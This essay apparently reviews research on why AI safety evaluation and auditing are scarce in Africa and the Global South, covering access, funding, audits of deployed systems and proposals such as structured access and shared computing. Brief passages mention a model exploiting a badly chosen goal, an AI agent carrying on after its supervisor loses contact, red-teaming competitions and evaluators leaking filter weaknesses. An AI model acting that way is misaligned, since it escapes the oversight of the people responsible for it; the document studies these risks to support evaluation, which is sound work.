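A refusal test examines only what the model writes. *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu et al., 2026) argues that the same reply can be harmless in one place and disastrous in another. It compares the problem to the global malaria campaign of the 1950s and 1960s, in which the World Health Organization used much the same eradication strategy everywhere. The strategy failed in Africa partly because money went to spraying while health systems there were too weak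 to treat existing cases.

The table gives some of the assumptions they question, with the failures a standard test might miss.

| Assumption | Conditions in many African settings | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Clinics have power and enough staff | 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity; the region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, against a WHO threshold of 4.45 | Nobody has time to check the model's bad advice |
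| A person can stop the system | Internet connections are slow or drop out | An AI agent carries on after its supervisor loses contact |
| People at risk use the model themselves | Many people are offline | AI-written incitement reaches them by radio or text message |
| The data describe the patients | About 1% of the world's health data comes from Africa | The model's advice suits diseases that are common elsewhere |

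Ireri and colleagues also object to how developers define severe harm. Anthropic and OpenAI set the economic threshold at hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Kenya's GDP is about $130 billion, so a disaster could destroy a year of its output without reaching that threshold. They propose 5% of a country's GDP instead, which is $6.5 billion for Kenya and about $41 million for São Tomé and Príncipe. California's $1 billion threshold is much lower than the companies' but still exceeds São Tomé and Príncipe's annual output.

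The lower threshold would matter more for some risks than others. A model that can shut down Kenya's power grid can probably attack larger grids too, so existing tests of hacking ability should detect the danger. Those tests would not detect a model that gives poor advice to many overstretched clinics. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million plan to bring AI tools to a thousand clinics in Rwanda and other African countries.

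Ireri and colleagues expect African settings to expose some faults more often, such as a model exploiting a badly chosen goal, because conditions there differ more from those in training. They do not claim that these faults are unique to Africa. A model that learns in training to exploit such a goal will do so in London as well as Lagos. Tests in African conditions are therefore useful to everyone, but a developer could also find some of the same faults by varying its own tests.

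The paper is an argument and includes no experiment in which a model passes a standard test and then fails in an African clinic. Orembo does give an example of this kind of failure, in which machine translation turned antibiotics into insecticides, from a preliminary report by the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. She is more concerned with slower harms, such as credit scoring that shuts out informal workers. Ireri and colleagues exclude such harms because they count only sudden harm that would not have happened without AI. The amount of safety work that seems to be missing therefore depends partly on what counts as safety.

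### Audits of systems in use

Some of the least tested systems are not language models. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) looked for published independent audits of AI systems used in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia. They found fewer than 20 from the past decade, even counting some looser assessments, although Latin America's public sector alone has 234 known algorithms. They found no fully published audit from sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean.

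Their most detailed case is a model that scores 3.9 million children in a South American country for risk and issues monthly alerts for the 5% with the highest scores. It predicts which children will enter a programme that separates them from their families, an outcome the developers chose because it was the easiest to predict. Officials, however, described the model as finding children whose rights were in danger.

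The model's reported score was 0.94 on a scale where 1 means that it ranks every child correctly and 0.5 is no better than chance. At the level that triggers an alert, however, it caught only 73% of the children who were later separated. Separation is also rare, affecting about 3 children in 1,000. Among 100,000 children, about 300 would be separated and the model would flag 5,000, including 73% of the 300, or 219. The share of alerts that were correct would be:

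219 ÷ 5,000 ≈ 4.4%

The model also scored 16- and 17-year-olds, although its developers had left them out of the training data. Eticas, the auditing organisation behind the paper, delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned the report never published it.

In Brazil, Eticas had broad access to data from Robot Laura, a system that predicts when hospital patients will deteriorate, because an international funder wanted the system inspected. The developer supplied 2,874 patient records, and the audit found that the system's alerts were right for 67.9% of men aged 18 to 39 but only 39.3% of women of that age. Amnesty International tried to audit a system that the Indian state of Telangana uses to match people's records, but could not get access. In Buenos Aires, a court had to order an examination of the city's facial recognition system, which police were allowed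 to use only to find fugitives. The examination found searches for more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list.

These cases qualify the paper's claim that the AI "black box" is largely a myth and that auditors mostly do not need a model's weights. The auditors needed records of what the systems had done, and Amnesty failed without them. But hospitals, governments and local developers held those records, and none of the four audits depended on permission from a large AI provider such as OpenAI or Alibaba.

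Dependence on foreign suppliers matters more once an audit has found a fault. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that a country has little bargaining power if it hosts none of the computers, holds none of the documentation and accounts for a small share of the supplier's sales. The documentation may be in one country, the training system in another and the people affected in a third, so each party can say that someone else is responsible. Galdon Clavell and Magaard expect a $200 million partnership between Anthropic and the Gates Foundation, announced in May 2026, to deepen this dependence. They accept that it will pay for useful services and public datasets, but warn that many health and education projects will rely on one company's model and benchmarks and face uncertainty when the subsidies end.

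Their account of bargaining power is plausible, but they base it on how the supply chain is organised and give no case of a foreign supplier refusing a government's request to repair a fault.

### What each explanation predicts

If foreign providers' control of models were the main reason safety research is missing, work that needs no special permission would be common. The researcher in Nairobi can test refusals through an API, and the researcher in Kano can repair a small open-weight model on her own machine. Only studies of a closed model's internals, or of a model its provider has restricted, would be rare.

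Some of the evidence needed to test this comes from *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, in which Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined 12 projects from 2022 to 2025 that evaluated AI for African languages or settings. None recorded access to an unreleased model or to the internals of a closed one. The table compares this and the other evidence with what each explanation predicts.

| If the main limit were | API tests | Repairs to small open models | Audits of systems in use | Studies of restricted models or closed internals |
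|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Common | Common | Common | Rare |
| Hardware | Common | Fairly common | Common | Common |
| Visas and contacts | Common | Common | Common | Rare |
| Money, training or priorities | Rare | Rare | Rare | Rare |
| What has happened | Growing, but in few languages | A few teams | Fewer than 20 in ten years | None in the 12 African projects |

A lack of local hardware would not prevent the studies in the last column if they ran on the provider's servers. It does limit work on the largest open-weight models, which few laboratories in the Global South can run.

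Access explains the last column well, but not why audits are so scarce. It also explains little of the difference between rich and poor countries, because most researchers in Berlin or Ohio cannot see the internals of a closed model either. The clearest exceptions are the British and American government institutes and a few established non-profits.

The first two columns are harder to judge because "common" has no agreed level. Much multilingual safety work uses ordinary APIs, and Indian researchers were using commercial APIs to test face recognition by 2021. Banerjee and colleagues, most of whom work in India, repaired open-weight models. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes SEALGuard, a safety filter for Southeast Asian languages built using LoRA and 266,000 prompts in nine languages. But some of the African studies are very small. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026)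 uses 100 harmful prompts. A native speaker checked the translations and also labelled 34 replies by hand, because the safeguards on Claude, the model used as judge, had blocked them. Limited access added some work but did not stop the study.

The timing also suggests that access was not the main limit. African researchers were already testing GPT-4o and Claude through APIs in 2024, but the Hausa, Somali and Yoruba studies above date from 2026. Something other than permission to use an API must have delayed these studies, perhaps a lack of money, interest or people with the right skills.

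### What the African projects lacked

Adan and colleagues also recorded what each project relied on. The table covers the six that African teams led and that ran models.

| Project | What it evaluated | Resources | What limited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uhura | Closed models on science questions and truthfulness, in six languages | APIs, with free credits from OpenAI | No view of internals; providers could end access |
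| AfroBench | Language models in 64 languages | Credits from Google Cloud and OpenAI | Credits expired |
| IrokoBench | Language models in 17 languages | Five short-term grants and credit schemes | No lasting source of computing |
| InkubaLM | A small language model built by the team | Free Microsoft credits for eight A100s | Microsoft could withdraw the credits |
| Sunbird | Speech recognition in two languages | A Hewlett Foundation grant, for about 20 GPU-hours | Money |
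| SAfriSenti | Detection of positive and negative opinions in five languages | University computers and paid cloud services, without a dedicated grant | Volunteers' time |

Four of the six relied at least partly on a provider's credits. Adan and colleagues conclude that African teams that controlled a study's design were at most partly independent unless they also controlled its resources. They admit that this link is partly built into their definitions, which count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. They also treat a foundation grant as under the team's control and a provider's credits as partly or wholly outside it, although both run out.

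Most of these projects used credits to pay for a publicly available service. If OpenAI had declined to renew AfroBench's credits, the team could have continued with money from elsewhere. The difference between credits and other funding matters more for a study that criticises the provider, because the provider decides whether to renew the credits. None of the schemes these projects used renews automatically, so a team that can test this year's models may be unable to test next year's.

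Only Uhura counts as a safety test in Adan and colleagues' classification, and it tests truthfulness and scientific knowledge rather than refusals. The other five teams had access to models and enough computing power to evaluate them, but chose other subjects. This suggests more access alone would not have produced much more safety research. However, the sample includes only projects that people finished and described publicly, so a team that gave up after a provider refused its request would not appear in it.

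One project led from abroad shows that the obstacle need not be model access or expensive hardware. A Barcelona team tested whether a model trained on fetal ultrasound scans from Spain worked in five African countries. The work needed only one consumer graphics card. African clinicians and researchers collected the local images and became co-authors, but the paper credits none of them with designing the model or analysing the results. Adan and colleagues attribute this to a lack of expertise, institutional capacity and authority at the African sites. Another possible reason is that the Barcelona team was testing its own model.

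Kenya's role in the joint tests of the international network of safety institutes is a similar case. For a test of AI agents in July 2025, Kenya wrote ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them and wrote the scoring guides, so Kenya had little control over how results in Swahili were scored. Automated judges disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 41% of results, depending on the judge, and did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili.

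However, Canada, a rich country, did not run models in that exercise or the one before it, according to the published records. The records do not show whether Kenya and Canada wanted to. Poor scoring also affects richer countries, since the automated judge did worst in Japanese in the earlier exercise.

### Money, priorities and training

The table of predictions cannot distinguish between lack of money, low priority and lack of training, because any of them would make all four kinds of work rare. Galdon Clavell and Magaard favour money as the explanation. Every audit and assessment by Eticas happened because a development bank, aid agency or UN programme chose to pay for it, and they argue that trained auditors will appear when someone funds the work. Their experience shows that small teams can do such work cheaply. But Eticas audits when it has a client, so it would see this pattern whatever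 the cause. It would also benefit if funders made audits compulsory, as Galdon Clavell and Magaard recommend.

The African red-teaming competition on Zindi attracted 320 people with only $5,000 in prizes, so many people were evidently willing and able to attack a model by hand. The turnout does not show that they could design a careful study or trace a failure to a model's activations, which takes much longer to learn. In *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025) argue that the continent must build its own expertise, partly to take a more active part in international AI governance.

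Ireri and colleagues also cite money as a practical obstacle. One co-author, Sienka Dounia, told Chege in 2025 that he met scepticism when he asked for access to models, but the paper's discussion of practical obstacles is mainly about API fees, hardware, missing local data and time. Ireri and colleagues appear to overstate the fees. They write that a project needing 50 million output tokens at $10 per million could cost $6,000 a month, but at that price the tokens cost $500. A project that used that many tokens every month would pay $6,000 over a year. Even $500 is half the $1,000 monthly budget used in the earlier examples.

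Government priorities explain some of the funding shortage. According to *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), African AI policies all present AI mainly as a means of development, while their treatment of safety is uneven and fairly shallow. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) found that only 26.8% of the African states it measured had taken any concrete action on safety, accuracy or reliability. Brazil's national AI plan allocates about $21 million to oversight, less than half a per cent of its budget of about $4.25 billion. Giving every researcher in Africa and Brazil access to a provider's models would not change these public spending choices.

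Visa restrictions probably have a narrower effect. A researcher who cannot attend a conference can still run an API test, but she has fewer chances to meet the people who arrange exceptions. Several of Uhura's authors worked at OpenAI, which also supplied the project's credits. It is unknown whether this connection helped the team get the credits.

None of these studies measures the effect of access alone. That would require comparing teams with similar money, training and interests but different access. OpenAI created a rough version of this comparison when it closed its fine-tuning service to new customers before established ones. If the excluded laboratories later published fewer repairs, access would be one possible reason, but the laboratories that kept access probably also had more money and experience.

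## Proposals for better access and less dependence

Some proposals would give researchers in the Global South deeper access to foreign companies' models, and others would reduce their need for those models. The proposals also differ in who must agree to them. A provider can give a researcher from Kano access on its own, while a safety institute under the African Union would need support from governments across the continent.

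### Structured access for vetted researchers

The researcher in Kano could not tell whether a filter or the model itself had stopped her English requests. Under structured access, she would apply to the provider, pass its checks and find out by running her tests on its servers with the filter switched off.

*Voice and Access in AI* (Adan, Trager et al., 2024) assesses how feasible this is for countries outside the few that lead in AI, along with other options such as building their own models. It proposes three approaches intended to also meet the leading countries' security and commercial concerns: interest alignment, participatory architecture and safety assurance.

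In a scheme for safety researchers, interest alignment would mean giving the provider and its government a reason to allow access, such as test results in languages their own staff cannot read. Participatory architecture would mean giving people from the affected countries a say in the rules, such as seats on the panel that chooses applicants, so that a company would no longer decide alone whether fraud in Hausa deserves study. Safety assurance would mean showing that access will not lead to leaks or misuse. Without this assurance, the provider could refuse to run tests that the panel had approved.

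Security is the provider's main reason to refuse deeper access. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who learned a filter's weak points could leak them, and that a malicious one could use a model without refusals to help with a cyberattack. Even token probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design. They propose borrowing safeguards from other industries, such as accounts that close automatically, logs of what each tester does, and confidentiality agreements. They also recommend giving testers only what their task requires. To find out which barrier failed, the researcher in Kano needs the filter switched off, but she doesn't need the activations. However, a confidentiality agreement would defeat the purpose if it let the provider stop her from publishing her findings.

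The scheme would also take up the provider's staff time. Charnock and colleagues suggest a single contact person for each evaluation and three standard levels of access, which would leave less to negotiate each time. A provider with few staff to spare may still serve the well-known British and American evaluators first. Even Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. That would be too short for a Hausa speaker to check 2,000 replies, which takes ten working days at 200 a day. A secure enclave, a sealed computing environment, can protect a model during testing, but current versions need everyone involved to be online at once, which is difficult when San Francisco is eight or nine hours behind Kano.

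No African law obliges a provider to agree to any of this. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. A company could probably comply by giving access only to European and American evaluators.

A researcher in Kano may also need her own university's approval. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) writes that a provider awarded her a workspace for 25 researchers, but her university, in the United States, required a review even of free AI tools. She reports that 18 days after requesting the review, she had received only an automatic ticket. This is one case, told by the applicant. A university in Kano might be slower, or might have no such rule and let the researcher start the same day.

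### Testing in exchange for access

AI providers increasingly need the language skills of researchers who speak Hausa or Somali. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) reports that major AI companies agreed in February 2026 to share usage data and develop multilingual benchmarks under the New Delhi Frontier AI commitments. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said the hard part was extending careful, community-led testing to thousands of languages and cultural settings.

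A laboratory in Kano could offer to red-team a new model in Hausa before its release. In return, it would ask for an unfiltered version and permission to use it in its own research. This could give the laboratory access to models that API credits can't buy. The provider would pay for computing and staff time, and someone would have to pay the Hausa speakers.

The laboratory risks becoming a source of cheap labour. In the African red-teaming competition on Zindi, the $5,000 in prizes came to 12 cents for each of the 42,329 attacks that people submitted, or $1.19 for each of the 4,216 that the organisers kept. In a private exchange, the provider might also keep the attacks and forbid the team to write about them. Supplying tests does not bring control over the results either, as Kenya's part in the joint test of AI agents showed.

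A written agreement could prevent most of this by setting hourly pay, letting the laboratory keep its data, allowing publication once the provider has had a fixed time to repair the fault, and reserving part of the access for questions the laboratory chooses. One laboratory cannot insist on these terms if the provider can hire other Hausa speakers, so laboratories would do better to agree on a standard contract together. Even then, the exchange suits widely spoken languages best, because a provider has far less to gain from tests in Igala than in Hausa, although the model may be less safe in Igala.

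### Regional institutions

A regional institute could negotiate such contracts and share out scarce specialists, and providers would have to vet only one body instead of possibly dozens. Orembo argues that most of Africa's 54 countries are unlikely to be able to run their own sophisticated evaluation bodies, and that one institute under the African Union could build on the Union's existing AI strategy and data policy. She wants civil society groups to have an integral role because they often see harms long before they appear in official reports.

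Lack of money need not prevent the creation of a new safety institute. Existing institutes have an average budget of about $10 million and a few dozen staff, according to Galdon Clavell and Magaard. In 2025 an African declaration on AI announced a continental fund of $60 billion. A budget of $10 million would use about 0.017% of that each year, though the fund may never receive the money.

Copying the existing institutes would be a mistake, however. Galdon Clavell and Magaard object that these bodies test the most advanced models and have no mandate to examine systems already in use, such as those that score welfare applicants. The Centre for Communication Governance's *Exploring AISIs for the Global South*, which maps institutes in ten countries and the European Union, similarly warns that their experience may not transfer to places with fewer resources and different risks. Orembo wants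 her institute to gather evidence from African deployments, which would avoid this fault. For that, it would need permission from the ministries and hospitals that hold the records of systems in use, rather than from the providers that control access to unreleased models. African governments would have to let a continental body inspect their own software, and some may be as reluctant as the companies.

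The institute exists only as Orembo's proposal of July 2026. A smaller body, the African Hub for AI Safety, Security and Peace at the University of Cape Town, is closer to operating. The UK government has announced the hub, with support from a British and Canadian aid programme. A university can start such work without a continental agreement, but it cannot make a ministry open its records, and the hub depends on two foreign governments for funding.

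#### The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI

Research organisations can also pool their work without waiting for governments. The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI began on 20 February 2026 at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Its founders include the Indian research organisation Digital Futures Lab, a centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, and ITS Rio in Brazil. Digital Watch lists five projects for the first year: multilingual benchmarks, a classification of gender-related harms, guidelines for governments that buy AI, better evaluation methods, and tests of AI tools for health workers.

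At the launch, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example of what the health tests might look for. When a pregnant woman's waters break, speakers of some African languages use a phrase that literally means "thrown away water". A model that translates word for word could miss an emergency. Finding such a fault requires a chat window and someone who knows the phrase, and in this case the network would supply that person.

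In May it announced a Global South AI Safety Report and hopes to publish the first edition before the 2027 AI summit in Switzerland, according to Digital Futures Lab's *Issue #32* (2026). It also sent a submission to the United Nations' dialogue on AI governance, asking for independent evaluation that doesn't rely on companies' reports about themselves.

Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the Madras centre, worried at the launch that several AI safety networks were starting at once and might compete. Checking whether companies keep the promises they made in New Delhi would set this network apart. Abhishek Singh, of the Indian government's AI programme, said he hoped the network would help with compliance. This work is needed because, as Tech Policy Press noted, the declaration that governments adopted at the summit has no mechanism for tracking voluntary commitments. The network cannot compel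 companies to hand over usage data, but it could publish a list of those that have not shared it.

### Local hosting and collective bargaining

Abdillahi's article for the Atlantic Council gives African governments four ways to reduce the risk of another suspension like that of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They could require companies to run models on servers in Africa, buy from more countries, develop AI on the continent, or negotiate as a bloc.

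Local servers would not have kept Fable 5 running, although they seem to offer the most direct protection. Abdillahi explains that American export control generally applies to the technology and the company, wherever the hardware is. If Anthropic had run the model in a data centre in Nairobi, it would still have controlled the weights and the accounts. The order covered every foreign person anywhere, so the company would have had to shut out Kenyan users of the Nairobi servers, just as it shut out those who connected to servers in Virginia. Only a copy that a Kenyan institution held and could run by itself would have kept working, and Anthropic does not distribute such copies.

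Local hosting would help researchers whose data cannot leave the country. The Kano researcher's ethics board might object to sending patients' messages abroad to fine-tune a model but approve the use of a service in Nigeria. Abdillahi warns, however, that requiring local hosting makes it more expensive to enter a market and could delay useful services in health and farming. A government could reduce that cost by requiring local servers only for sensitive data.

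Buying Chinese models as well as American ones leaves a country with two foreign dependencies, and Abdillahi thinks building capacity in Africa could take five to ten years. She therefore considers collective negotiation the most urgent option. Governments could work through the African Union, a smaller regional body or the continental free trade area, and ask for a formal role in any talks about restoring access.

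Her own account of the June events suggests that an agreement would have to be in force well before the next suspension order. The suspension lasted less than three weeks, and she accepts that African institutions move slowly. The agreement might require notice before a suspension, or let vetted safety researchers finish the studies they had begun. The second provision would need the US government's consent, because a company cannot exempt anyone from an export order.

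It is also doubtful that Africa has enough to bargain with. The European Union is a rich bloc, yet its cybersecurity agency lost its place in Project Glasswing when the order came. But 54 states endorsed the African declaration on AI in April 2025, so a common position is possible, and governments have some influence as customers. They could all put the same clause in public contracts, giving independent testers access to each system and its records. Companies could accept that for most systems without asking the US government for permission. Amir Banifatemi, of the technology company Cognizant, complained at the launch of the New Delhi network that "there is no penalty of not being safe", and losing a contract would be such a penalty.

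### Subsidised use

In May 2026, Anthropic and the Gates Foundation committed $200 million over four years to health, life sciences, education and economic mobility, in the United States and abroad. Dastin reported for Reuters that Anthropic's half consists of staff support and Claude credits, while the foundation supplies grants, programme design and expertise.

Safety research is not one of the four areas, and the announcement names no programme for it, though some of the planned work is related. The partners intend to build benchmarks for health tasks, which could catch dangerous medical mistakes but would not test whether a model helps someone commit fraud. They also intend to pay for data in African languages and release it publicly. The researcher in Kano might use Hausa data to improve a small model before teaching it to refuse harmful requests.

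Setting aside one per cent of the commitment for independent evaluation would help her more. That is $2 million, or $500,000 a year. At $360 each, the cost of the earlier Swahili test, it would pay for nearly 1,400 tests a year, or fewer once native speakers had been paid to check the replies. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that funders should make independent evaluation a condition of their money, and say that no major funder of AI in the Global South yet does so. The Gates Foundation could impose this condition far more easily than a clinic could. The money should come from the foundation's half, so that evaluators of Claude do not depend on Anthropic for their credits.

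Subsidised projects may also come to rely on one company's model. A ministry that builds its disease forecasts around Claude may have to pay full price in 2030. Janet Zhou, a director at the foundation, told Reuters that the partners chose to emphasise public goods partly because governments feared lock-in and a loss of sovereignty. Public datasets partly address this concern because they work with any company's model, but the planned connectors, which link Claude to other software, may be harder to reuse.

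Researchers who rely on subsidised access to AI often cannot tell when it will end. Lavinda examined the public terms of ten programmes that gave academics AI models or computing in September 2026. Six did not state how long access lasted, and seven reported no measure of use or results. The four programmes that AI companies did not run were all in the United States or Canada. She suggests that programmes report how many awards lead to use and how long that takes. A laboratory comparing models over two years would benefit more from a fixed end date than from this reporting.

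Lower prices could reach people who never win an award. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* draws on the history of medicines, where shared patents and licences with different terms for different markets brought drugs to more people. Different prices would work well for AI too, because a provider could charge less in Nigeria. It would need to stop people from reselling cheap access elsewhere, probably with more identity checks. Shared patents would do less for safety research, because a patent licence would not give the researcher in Kano the weights that the company behind a closed model keeps to itself.

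### Shared public computing

CIPESA, an African digital policy organisation, proposes a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory that many countries fund together. A central hub would coordinate a network of research centres and give researchers from developing countries time on its computers. This would help them use open-weight models, since few laboratories have the computing power to run the largest ones or repeat their experiments often enough.

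A version for safety research could be small. At the prices used by Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues (2025), in *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South*, an H100 costs $33,000, plus 30% for the rest of the server. Sixty-four of them would cost:

64 × $33,000 × 1.3 ≈ $2.7 million

If the chips were busy 70% of the time, they would provide about 392,000 GPU-hours a year, enough for more than 300 studies like the 1,200-hour comparison in Kano. Renting the same hours at the global average price would cost about $2.9 million a year, so the purchase would pay for itself quickly, even including the cost of staff, power and a building. Sixteen of the chips could run Qwen3.8-Max while the others did smaller jobs.

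Deciding who gets computing time is harder than settling the price. Start-ups and ministries would want it as well as safety researchers, and most of the African evaluation projects that had computing power used it for subjects other than safety. The members could reserve a share of the hours for safety work, but this would help only if enough people applied to use them. The chips would still come from an American company, and the facility would not give anyone access to the internals of closed models.

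### Training national or regional models

A country that trained its own model would know what was in the training data and could give its researchers every version. Malagon and colleagues asked whether Brazil and Mexico could afford to train one. They assumed a model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. Training a model on that scale takes about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. They called such a model "strategically sufficient", meaning good enough for schools, courts and public offices, though less capable than the best models.

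They then compared two chips, the H100 and the older A100, and two schedules, 90 and 150 days. The number of chips is:

chips = operations ÷ (seconds of training × peak speed × 0.552)

The last number allows for the time chips spend waiting. For H100s at 2,000 trillion operations a second over 90 days (7.8 million seconds), the formula gives about 350 chips. The table combines the formula's chip counts with the study's published costs.

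| Chip and schedule | Chips | Hardware | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 90 days | 350 | $13.8 million | $0.1 million |
| H100, 150 days | 210 | $8.3 million | $0.1 million |
| A100, 90 days | 2,240 | $32.3 million | $0.3–0.4 million |
| A100, 150 days | 1,340 | $19.4 million | $0.3–0.4 million |

Training for 150 days instead of 90 cuts the number of chips needed by 40%, so Malagon and colleagues recommend longer training runs as a policy. Electricity costs the same because fewer chips run for longer. All four plans cost less than their $52 million ceiling, which they based on a Mexican internet programme. They conclude that such a model is affordable and that newer chips make it much cheaper.

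The first conclusion is better supported than the second. The published costs are almost the same for both countries, although the method includes a 16% Brazilian import duty. Adding the duty would raise the cost of the cheapest plan in Brazil to about $9.6 million. The assumed speed matters more. It works out to over 1,100 trillion useful operations a second from each H100, whereas the earlier estimate for a Hausa experiment used 400 trillion. At that slower speed, the 90-day plan would need about 960 H100s and cost $41 million in Mexico, which is still under the ceiling but more than the study's figure for A100s.

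The costs also leave out staff, data and failed attempts. Malagon and colleagues wrote that export controls were not the bottleneck, because the plans needed far fewer than 50,000 chips. That reasoning no longer applies to Brazil, which has needed an American licence for any number of such chips since November 2026. The new rule does not single out Mexico.

A small South African company trained InkubaLM with free Microsoft credits, which shows that a model can be built without a national budget. Because the company owned the model, it controlled the design, but it trained the model on machines it did not own.

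For safety research alone, a national model is an expensive choice. The $8.4 million for the cheapest plan would pay for about 34 of the $244,000 training runs that could show whether more Hausa in the training data makes a model safer. If a government still wants the larger model for its schools and courts, its researchers should ask for the model's intermediate versions and training data, which cost little to save.

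The table matches each proposal to the limits it would ease and those it would leave in place.

| Proposal | Limits it would ease | Limits it would leave | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured access | Hidden filters and internals; restricted models | Money and training; the provider can end access | Provider, and the US government if it imposes controls |
| Testing in exchange for access | The same, for languages that the provider needs | Little to offer in small languages | Provider |
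| African Union safety institute | Scarce evaluators; lack of a common negotiator | Access to models and records until their holders agree | African governments, funders, providers |
| Global South Network for Trustworthy AI | Missing benchmarks and local evidence | Closed internals; hardware | Member organisations and funders |
| Local hosting | Data that cannot go abroad; slow connections | American orders to the provider | National government and provider |
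| Collective bargaining | Weak position of single countries; sudden loss of access | Hardware and training | African governments, providers, the US government for exemptions |
| Subsidised use | API fees | Closed internals; reliance on the provider | Provider and funder |
| Shared public computing | Hardware for large open-weight models and repeated experiments | Closed models; foreign chips | Funders and host countries |
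| National or regional models | Unknown training data; dependence on foreign releases | Foreign chips; scarce staff | National governments, and the US government where chips need a licence |
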